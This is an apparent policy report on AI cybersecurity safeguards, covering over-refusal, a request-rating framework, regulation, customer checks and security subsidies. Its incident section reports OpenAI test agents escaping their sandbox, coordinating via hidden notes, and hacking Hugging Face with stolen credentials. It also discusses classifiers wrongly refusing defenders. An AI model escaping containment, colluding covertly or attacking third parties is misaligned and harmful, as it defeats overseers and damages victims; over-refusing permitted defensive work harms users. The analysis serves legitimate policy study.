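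In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, and users sent both models similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks must have been unnecessary. Fewer blocks alone do not show that the safeguards are as robust, since a classifier that missed more misuse would also block less.

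### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose a more systematic way to decide what a model should refuse. Their framework rates what a request would produce, using five properties they developed with security practitioners. They chose this approach because they think banning whole topics turns away too many defenders and a user's stated purpose is too easy to fake.

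| Property | Question | Ratings, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer carry out? | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm? | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer require? | Non-expert; apprentice; practitioner; expert |
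| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve security? | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often would defenders ask for this? | Extremely rare; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

A series of requests about a company's own code illustrates the first property. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw contributes meaningfully. If the user also asked the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model would be automating nearly the whole attack.

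The framework estimates harm from a single answer, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage, but it estimates benefit across all users, because defenders gain a little from each of many routine requests. More complex answers can raise both estimates, since an answer that would normally take ten years' experience to produce could help a novice attacker or an understaffed hospital.

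The developer still has to choose a policy. A very strict policy might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while others use all five properties and permit more. The ratings can also separate requests that existing schemes treat alike. For example, MITRE ATT&CK uses the same class for making a program start automatically on a Windows computer and on a certain network device, but Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and much more common among legitimate users.

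Because the framework does not consider who is asking, the hospital's tester and the criminal get the same answer. The paper suggests combining it with identity checks so that verified professionals can do more. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about some ratings, especially frequency, and that rating one request at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts. It does not show how to rate requests automatically, which a provider with millions of users would need to do. The framework is a clear way to write and compare policies, but the paper does not yet show that a working classifier based on it could make fewer mistakes.

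### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI safeguards caused a practical problem for a company under attack by wrongly refusing its defenders. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The main one was an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, it explained that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers it uses on public products so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

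In May, agents that were supposed to work separately in training runs started leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July.

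Within a day the agents had a new message board and access to the internet. They were looking for answers to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it. They found 14 users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and copied four private code repositories. The research organisation METR later counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

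Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts. To work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure does not name the models, but DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

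The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it usually takes, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for verified defenders.

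The refusals appear to have been mistakes even by the providers' own standards. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should not block, and says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. Linder and colleagues use a similar task, searching a network log for signs of intrusion, as an example of significant defensive benefit. A classifier that blocks requests because they contain attack commands, without considering what the user wants done with them, will block incident responders when they have the most such commands to analyse.

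One case shows that this can happen in a real emergency, but not how often it does. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. It also had the staff and computers to run a large model itself, which a small hospital probably would not have. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack. The company has some interest in that conclusion because its business is built around openly shared models, but it also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

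The incident also did not test whether safeguards can stop an attacker, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the relevant ones. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, which is plausible but is a judgement made in hindsight. The alert of 27 June is stronger evidence about monitoring. The tool detected a problem two weeks before the break-in, and people decided to let the test continue.

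### Making safeguards a legal duty

A provider has commercial reasons to loosen its safeguards. Customers whose work it wrongly blocks can complain or leave, whereas the victims of misuse it fails to catch are usually not its customers. A legal duty can correct for this, but it has to be specific enough to enforce without tying companies to methods that will soon be out of date. A rule that every provider must run a classifier is easy to check but doesn't ensure that the classifier works. A duty to take "appropriate" measures allows for better methods, but a regulator or court then has to decide what was appropriate.

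Audits can supply the evidence for that decision if independent testers measure missed misuse, wrongful blocking and delay together. A regulator that looked only at missed misuse would encourage providers to widen their safety margins, which would block or delay more legitimate work by people like Hugging Face's responders.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models against deliberate attack, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

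A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and companies that do not sign it have to show compliance in some other way. Signatories must always assess four risks, including "cyber offence", which covers models that make large attacks easier to launch or more damaging. Their safeguards must withstand jailbreaks. The code gives refusal training, filtering of inputs and outputs, and staged access as examples, but leaves the choice to the developer. Signatories must generally also let independent evaluators test their models. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither the Act nor the code limits how much misuse safeguards may miss or how much legitimate use they may block.

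The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far its duties cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face incident. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties as other developers, although they have no accounts to monitor or suspend once the weights are released.

California relies more on disclosure. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so its published promises about safeguards are partly enforceable.

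Liability would go further by making providers pay for harm that better safeguards would have prevented, but claims would be hard to prove. A hospital would have to show that the attackers used a particular model, that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, and that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. The last point is hard to show if the attackers could have used an open-weight model instead. New EU rules on defective products will cover software from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so a patient might be able to claim even though the hospital could not. No court has yet decided whether a weak safeguard counts as a defect under those rules.

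## Customer checks by companies that run AI models

A classifier cannot distinguish a hospital's penetration tester from a criminal who types the same words, but a customer check gives the AI company some evidence of who is typing. For decades, governments have required banks to check their customers. AI companies mostly do so voluntarily, and mostly for customers who want fewer refusals than the general public gets.

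### Seven steps and three customers

Under a full know-your-customer (KYC) duty, the provider asks who the customer is and verifies the answer against a source that is harder to fake, such as a passport or a company register. If the customer is a company, the provider must also identify its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately control it. A 2024 US proposal counted anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership as a beneficial owner, according to *Cloud Services Compliance*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The provider checks these names against government sanctions lists and assigns the customer a risk tier, which determines how much evidence it requests and how closely it watches the account. It then monitors use, reports suspicious activity to the authorities, and keeps records that investigators can request.

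A hypothetical inference provider has three customers. The first is a six-person start-up that tests the security of hospitals' networks. The second is an anonymous buyer with a new email address who offers cryptocurrency for $500 of *API credits*, which are prepaid use of a model by the buyer's own software. The third is a reseller in another country that buys access in bulk and sells it to 20,000 people through its own app.

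| Step | Start-up | Anonymous buyer | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Company name, address and registration number | A name, if the buyer will give one | Company details |
| Verify identity and ownership | Company register, founders' passports | Passport and live photo, or no sale | Company register and owners' passports |
| Screen against sanctions lists | Company and founders | Name on the passport | Company and owners, but not the 20,000 users |
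| Assign a risk tier | Medium, since its ordinary work resembles an attack | High | High, since the users are unknown |
| Monitor use | Compare targets with the hospitals that hired it | Look for attacks and linked accounts | Look for attacks by single users, if the reseller labels them |
| Report suspicion | Testing of a network outside its contracts | Signs of an attack or a stolen identity | Attacks that the reseller fails to stop |
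| Keep records | Contracts, payments, log-ins | Wallet address, log-ins | Payments, plus the reseller's own customer records |

A start-up has good reason to cooperate with customer checks and could lose its business if it misbehaves. An anonymous buyer has to produce a real identity document, use somebody else's, or go to another provider. Resellers are harder to deal with, because a reseller can answer every question honestly and the provider will still not know who is using the model. A duty on providers to check their customers therefore needs a matching duty on resellers to check theirs. Instead of handing over names, a reseller could attach a code to each user's requests, so that the provider could block one user without cutting off the rest.

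### From banks to cloud computing

Donald Trump signed the first US order to bring such checks to computing on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term as president. Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), covered *infrastructure as a service*, which means renting computers over the internet. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks, then moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have to keep each customer's name, national identification number and payment details, along with the internet address and time of each log-in. Commerce would also be able to ban or restrict accounts linked to a foreign country or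 person with a record of such attacks.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the banking model to AI development. They wanted cloud companies to identify customers who used more than a set amount of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Cloud companies can easily measure usage because they already bill by the hour for each chip. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. The proposal covered the training of frontier models. Egan and Heim explicitly excluded the computing power used to run models after training, though they thought overseeing it might become useful later.

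In October 2023 President Biden's order on AI directed Commerce to require reports when foreign customers used US clouds to train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to require foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify their customers. In January 2024 Commerce proposed one rule to carry out both presidents' orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

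Commerce had already asked for comments on the 2021 order and received 21. The comments showed that cloud companies normally asked for an email address and a means of payment before opening an account, but collected no standard set of data. Commenters worried that compliance would be expensive. Some thought capable hackers would get past any identity check, and others thought the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by adjusting its proposed standards to a company's size and risk, and offering an exemption to companies that could show good practice against abuse.

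The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal rules, showed no final version in February 2026. Neither is an official record, and a formal withdrawal could be missing from both.

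Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the duty on foreign resellers. The 2021 order remained in force, and the White House (2025) listed it among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump has since extended that emergency to 1 April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore still finish the 2021 order's part on verifying foreign cloud customers without a new law.

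Later US rules have focused on chips. A January 2025 rule introduced a customer vetting form for the chip industry, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, companies that receive the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing them over the internet. This requirement could affect a Chinese cloud company, but it does not require an American inference provider to check a customer who buys $500 of credits.

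The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to identify a model's users either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the computing thresholds that trigger duties in EU, US and UK policy and found that all of them cover only the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it. China's rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, do require providers to authenticate their users' real identities.

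### Renting computers and buying answers

The 2021 order covers services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". That includes cloud companies that rent out bare machines, but probably not inference providers, which sell answers from a model they have already installed. Even a finished Commerce rule might therefore have covered a foreign criminal who rented American machines to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not one who bought Kimi's answers from an American company.

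| How the criminal group gets a model | Would a check on renting computers identify the group? | Would a check on buying model outputs identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, bought from its developer | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model, bought from a domestic inference provider | No, only the provider | Yes |
| Open-weight model, run on rented domestic machines | Yes | No |
| Either kind, bought through a reseller | No | Only if the reseller also checks |
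| Open-weight model, bought from a foreign provider | No | Only if that country has such a rule |
| Open-weight model, run on the group's own machines | No | No |

Within the US, a duty on the sale of outputs would cover companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, whose main business is running open-weight models for others, and large clouds that offer the same service. It would also have to cover *routers* such as OpenRouter, which give a customer one account and pass each request to one of many providers. It would not apply to Moonshot's own service in Beijing unless the US found a way to regulate sales by foreign companies.

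Checks on the sale of model outputs are harder to run than checks on rented computing power. Ansari points out that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for training cover large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while those for model use must cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. An app developer may send thousands of people's requests through one account, and an attacker can spread one operation across many accounts.

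Customer checks are harder to target at cyberattacks because an attack can cost so little. Egan and Heim's scheme depends on a threshold that spares ordinary customers. Such a threshold is easy to find for training, because a run at the level in Biden's order (10²⁶ operations) costs tens of millions of dollars. In AISI's attack tests, however, one successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $50, and a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Any spending threshold low enough to catch such attacks would also catch nearly every paying customer. At a hypothetical $1 per check, a provider with 100 million users would spend $100 million, almost all of it on people who will never ask about an exploit.

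Basing identity checks on what the customer wants to do is more practical. A provider could sell ordinary use to anyone and require identification only from people who want help with exploits or penetration testing. A classifier would still have to recognise such requests, so some of its mistakes would carry over to the customer check. But a mistake would do the customer less harm, since a tester who was wrongly blocked could regain access by proving who they are.

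Much of the necessary technology already exists. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. That use is weak evidence of how well the technology would work in regulation. Ansari also assigned the readiness ratings alone, and a second rater checked only seven, agreeing exactly on five. Ansari found that the methods are ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

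### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both built voluntary programmes in 2026 that use identity in this way. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By autumn, Anthropic had moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now lets a verified individual use Claude Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

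OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. Anthropic has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence and security | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan, organisations, governments | Individuals: identity check and a physical security key. Organisations: business verification | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
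| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, company-controlled log-ins | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and special models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on a paid plan | Photo identification or business registration, a description of the work, a second proof of identity at log-in | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
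| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing experience, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Detailed review together with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, and it warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. OpenAI also says some refusals will continue. It requires a further approval, beyond Daybreak Red, for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model.

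The invented start-up could meet Anthropic's requirements, though they are strict. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted test report. It then needs separate approval to work for hospitals, because the basic grant covers only its own systems. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. Both the start-up and any company that might be attacked would do well to apply before they need access.

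OpenAI's standard programme suits the start-up less well. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits use to an organisation's internal security work and rules out security services sold to others. A firm paid to test hospitals' security would have to use a separate partner programme. The restriction addresses the reseller problem by barring all customers from passing access on, but it also keeps defenders who work for paying clients out of the standard programme.

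Both companies also want to see what approved customers do. Anthropic's programme normally requires it to keep customers' data so that it can look for misuse. In April, organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data could not join (Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*). By December, those with an exemption for its strongest models could join for internal work. Anthropic is also introducing a system in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud and Anthropic runs the detection (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). OpenAI covers data retention in a separate agreement. For software access to GPT-6 Cyber, it generally requires customers whose data it does not keep to have an additional safety-processing system.

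Under the contract, a business that joins OpenAI's programme is responsible for everything done with its approved accounts and may not share or sell the access. If it breaks the terms and a third party suffers, it must cover OpenAI's resulting costs. These terms give the business a reason to watch its own staff, but they would do little to deter a criminal who applied under a false name. OpenAI says on the application form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

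An important advantage of a voluntary programme over a general duty is that applicants want something, so they put up with questions that would drive away ordinary customers. Its weakness is that attackers do not have to apply. A criminal group can use an ordinary account and try to get past the normal safeguards, or go to a provider that asks only for payment. A general duty would force every domestic provider to check its customers, including companies that run open-weight models and have little commercial reason to do so. If a duty is worth imposing, most of the benefit will probably come from those companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic already check the customers to whom they give the most dangerous help.

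Neither company's programme rules include the number of impostors the company has rejected or the number of approved accounts it has caught misusing a model. Without these numbers, the strictness of the forms is weak evidence of how well the checks work.

### The record in banking

Banks have far more experience with customer checks, and most of it is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

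These estimates are rough, because nobody can measure criminal income directly. They include the money that authorities seize, but not other possible benefits of the rules, such as discouraging some crimes and supplying evidence for prosecutions. Nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules. Still, the figures make it difficult to expect an identity check alone to stop a well-organised ransomware group.

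An experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014) bears more directly on AI. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies anonymously, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies in about 180 countries. Under international standards, such firms should identify their customers. In 48% of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the US and UK.

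The experiment suggests that a rule's effect depends on whether anyone checks that companies comply. A regulator of inference providers could run the same test cheaply by trying to buy API credits under invented names and publishing the results. Without a test like this, providers that follow the rule would bear the cost of compliance, while the criminal group would still find a provider that ignores it.

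Know-your-customer (KYC) checks may also be less effective in AI than in banking. A bank that becomes suspicious may still be able to freeze the money. An inference provider can close the account, but it cannot take back an exploit the customer has already copied, so identifying the customer at that point helps only investigators.

A customer check can have three effects. It *prevents* an attack if the attacker cannot get the model. It *deters* one if the attacker could get the model but fears being caught. It makes an attack *traceable* if investigators can use the provider's records to find out who was responsible. Companies' current checks are likely to do best at deterring people with something to lose, such as a hobbyist in Manchester who would have to show a passport. A criminal in a country that does not extradite its citizens has much less to fear from having a name on file. In the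 invented example of 1,500 groups, stopping every novice saved only $60 million out of $360 million. A check that deterred the same people would save no more than that, and less if some found another way.

Traceability can still be useful when deterrence fails. If a provider can link several accounts to one payment card, it can close them together, and its records may lead investigators to victims who do not yet know about the intrusion. The 2021 order gave tracing attackers as one of its purposes, because they were switching servers and destroying evidence before officials could obtain records through the courts.

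### Ways round the check

Requiring providers to check their customers does not affect a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. This gap is somewhat limited because the strongest open models need expensive specialised chips, and a group without them has to rent machines or pay someone else for access to the model. If sellers of both services checked their customers, only groups willing to buy and maintain the hardware could run these models unchecked. The checks would therefore be least effective against the skilled groups and states that do the most damage per attack, since they are more likely to buy the hardware.

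Using a stolen identity is the cheaper way to get access, and the NCSC says attackers already buy illegally resold access to closed models. Companies have responded by making approved accounts harder to steal or share. Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individuals in its programme to use a physical security key, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Anthropic may ask an applicant for a live photograph, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived software keys even in its lowest tier. These measures protect honest members' accounts but do less against a criminal who pays someone with a clean record to apply, although doing so costs the criminal money and creates a witness.

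No single country can solve the problem of foreign providers. If American companies demand passports and companies elsewhere do not, customers who dislike the check will leave, including many honest people as well as criminals. Egan and Heim relied on US dominance in cloud computing to make a national scheme effective at first, with shared international standards to follow. Dominance helps less with model use, because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A US legal duty to check customers would still deny attackers the best closed models for those months, but the developers' own checks already provide much of that protection. The additional benefit of a legal duty would come mainly from making American open-weight providers less convenient than foreign ones, which could hinder novices more than professionals.

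### Privacy and exclusion

A provider that knows both a customer's name and every question the customer asks holds a very sensitive record. Checking model outputs involves a privacy trade-off because the useful evidence is often the text itself. Egan and Heim could argue that their scheme involved no such trade-off because cloud companies already know how much computing power each customer uses. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. The records could also attract thieves. A list of penetration testers, with copies of their passports and details of the hospitals they are testing, would be very valuable to a criminal group.

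Providers can reduce this risk by keeping less customer data. An outside company can check a passport and tell the provider only whether it passed, and a law could set a deadline for deleting documents. OpenAI already uses a verification company, Persona, to check businesses, but that does not show how little data OpenAI itself keeps. Storing logs in the customer's own cloud, as Anthropic plans, protects them from a breach at Anthropic but leaves them exposed if an attacker gets into the customer's systems. Requiring identity checks only for advanced security work would protect privacy more than any of these measures, because most people would never have to identify themselves.

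The more immediate danger for small defenders is failing the check. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier at both companies, with some exceptions at OpenAI, so an independent penetration tester with twenty years' experience may get less help than a junior employee of an accredited firm. Anthropic's October rules allow it to refuse organisations because of the legal environment they operate in, the risk that somebody could compel them to hand over access, or the customers they serve. For instance, it is more cautious with firms that work mainly for the military, intelligence agencies or police. Each reason has some basis in security, but together they could exclude competent defenders in countries that already have few.

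People who fail the check, or never apply, still face the ordinary safeguards, which can irritate users by blocking trivial requests. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described being blocked in April while asking Claude Code about configuration options for Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. As long as that continues, defenders almost need to pass the check to do their jobs, and wrongly rejecting an applicant does more harm than it would if the public version were less restrictive.

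There are partial remedies. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and keep any lower tier they already have. Companies could accept references from professional bodies in place of a long trading history, and a law could require companies to explain rejections and let applicants appeal to a person. A government could also vouch for hospitals and other public services as a group, so that each did not have to prove its identity to every provider.

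Security requirements can exclude an organisation that has no trouble proving who it is. A hospital with two IT staff could easily show who it is and describe its security work. But for Defense Access, Anthropic also requires it to confirm that staff log in with a second proof of identity and that it replaces its software keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the log-ins must also resist phishing. These measures would make the hospital safer anyway, but its two IT staff would have to find time to put them in place.

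## Paying for defenders to adopt AI

A hospital with two IT staff may know what security work it should do but lack the money or staff time to do it. Governments, charities and AI companies can pay for some of that work. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help do so, as much as the US Congress had set aside over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. A subsidy improves security only if the recipient would otherwise have done too little and the subsidy buys what the recipient lacks.

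### Why organisations spend too little

When attackers shut down a water utility, the utility pays for repairs and loses some revenue. Its customers may lose far more, as restaurants close and clinics send patients elsewhere. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. A utility that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. It may also put off spending that would benefit itself, because resilience is almost impossible to quantify until an attack comes, as a commentary from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, points out.

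Shared software has a related problem. Thousands of organisations may rely on the same *open-source software*, code that anyone can read, copy and change. If one pays to fix a flaw, the others get the fix for free, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call such a fix a *public good*. Protection can also spill over between connected networks. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) describes how this leads organisations to rely on each other's efforts and invest too little overall. In the mathematical model of *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), improving a security product at the same price can even reduce the number of people who buy it, because its buyers make the network safer for others, some of whom then decide they no longer need it.

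Some networks are only as safe as their weakest member. Suppose ten clinics share a patient-records system, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach all the records. Nine clinics would each withstand an attack 99% of the time, and the tenth 80% of the time. If the attacker tries all ten, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 27%. Bringing the tenth clinic up to 99% cuts that chance to 10%, while improving the other nine to 99.9% cuts it only to 21%. Money is therefore best spent on the weakest clinic, which may be the least able to pay and would receive only part of the benefit.

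Organisations can also spend too much on some kinds of security, because attackers who give up on one hospital may move on to its neighbours. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that organisations therefore buy too much private defence and too little shared threat intelligence. In the paper's formal model, attackers gain an advantage as a defender has more systems to protect, but the advantage disappears if everything the defender learns on one system helps on the others. The paper extends this to many separate organisations informally, without a proof. This argument is most convincing for criminals who want money from anyone, and least convincing for a state that wants to damage a particular power station. It also supports subsidising shared warnings and software, which protect other organisations instead of sending attackers towards them.

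### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known estimate of how much an organisation should spend comes from a model that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, explain it for managers. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with existing defences, *L* the loss if one happens, and *z* the extra money spent on security. *S(z, v)* is the chance of a breach after that spending. The organisation then chooses *z* to get the largest value of:

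*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. The model assumes that the organisation knows *v* and *L*, that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring that chance close to zero but never to zero. For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds *vL/e*, where *e* is about 2.718, or roughly 37% of the expected loss before the investment.

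One case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that *S = v × e^(−kz)*, where a larger *k* means more effective security. The best spending is then *ln(kvL)/k*, or nothing if *kvL* is below 1. As a share of the expected loss, this is *ln(x)/x*, where *x = kvL*. The share is low when security works badly, because little of it is worth buying, and when security works very well, because a small amount is enough. It peaks at 1/*e*, or 37%, when *x* equals *e*.

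The 37% is a ceiling, and the right amount to spend is often well below it. More vulnerable systems do not always warrant more spending, because the same money can achieve more on a moderately weak system than on a very weak one.

Later work extended the ceiling to many other versions of *S*, but Gordon, Loeb and Zhou cite two papers showing that it can fail when the model's assumptions don't hold. In a hypothetical case, if replacing an old control system costs $150,000 and removes an expected loss of $200,000, while a partial replacement achieves nothing, the owner should spend 75% of the expected loss. The original model also treats the threat as fixed, but Bono finds that the best level of spending is higher when attackers adapt to defences.

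### What a utility leaves out

A hypothetical water utility has a 20% chance of a serious breach this year, which would cost the utility $1 million and its customers $8 million. Spending $50,000 in total on security would halve the chance of a breach, $100,000 would cut it to a third of its original level, $150,000 to a quarter, and so on. This pattern belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied.

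| | No extra spending | Best for the utility alone | Best for the utility and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $0 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Utility's expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| Customers' expected loss | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $267,000 |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $1,800,000 | $950,000 | $550,000 |

Closing the $200,000 spending gap would reduce expected losses by $600,000, but the utility would get only $67,000 of that benefit, so it has no financial reason to close the gap itself. It would agree to do the extra work if somebody else paid at least $133,000. The utility's own best spending level is 25% of its expected loss, and the best level for everyone is 14% of the total expected loss, so both are below the 37% ceiling.

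Many grants instead pay a fixed share of whatever the recipient spends. The utility would then spend $250,000 only if the grant covered eight-ninths of each dollar, because its customers bear eight-ninths of the loss. A grant that covered 60% would raise its spending to only about $108,000. In practice the gap may be smaller, since many utilities are public bodies whose boards care about their customers. The right subsidy is also hard to set because nobody knows the customers' losses precisely.

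### Six forms of support

A sponsor can give defenders money or pay for something they need. The choice affects who can use the help and what defenders still have when it ends.

| Form | Who usually qualifies | What it buys | When funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits | Defenders whom an AI company approves | Use of that company's models | The recipient pays or stops using them, but keeps any fixes it has installed |
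| Cash grants | Public bodies that apply, often with a plan and some money of their own | Equipment, software, contractors | Licences and contracts lapse unless local budgets cover them |
| Free public services | Eligible organisations that sign up | Scans, warnings, help during an attack | Every user loses the service at once |
| Staff and training | Organisations with few or no security staff | Skilled people's time and new skills | The helpers leave, while trained employees may stay or find better-paid jobs |
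| Prizes | Teams that enter a contest | New tools that work well enough to win | The tools remain, but somebody has to maintain them |
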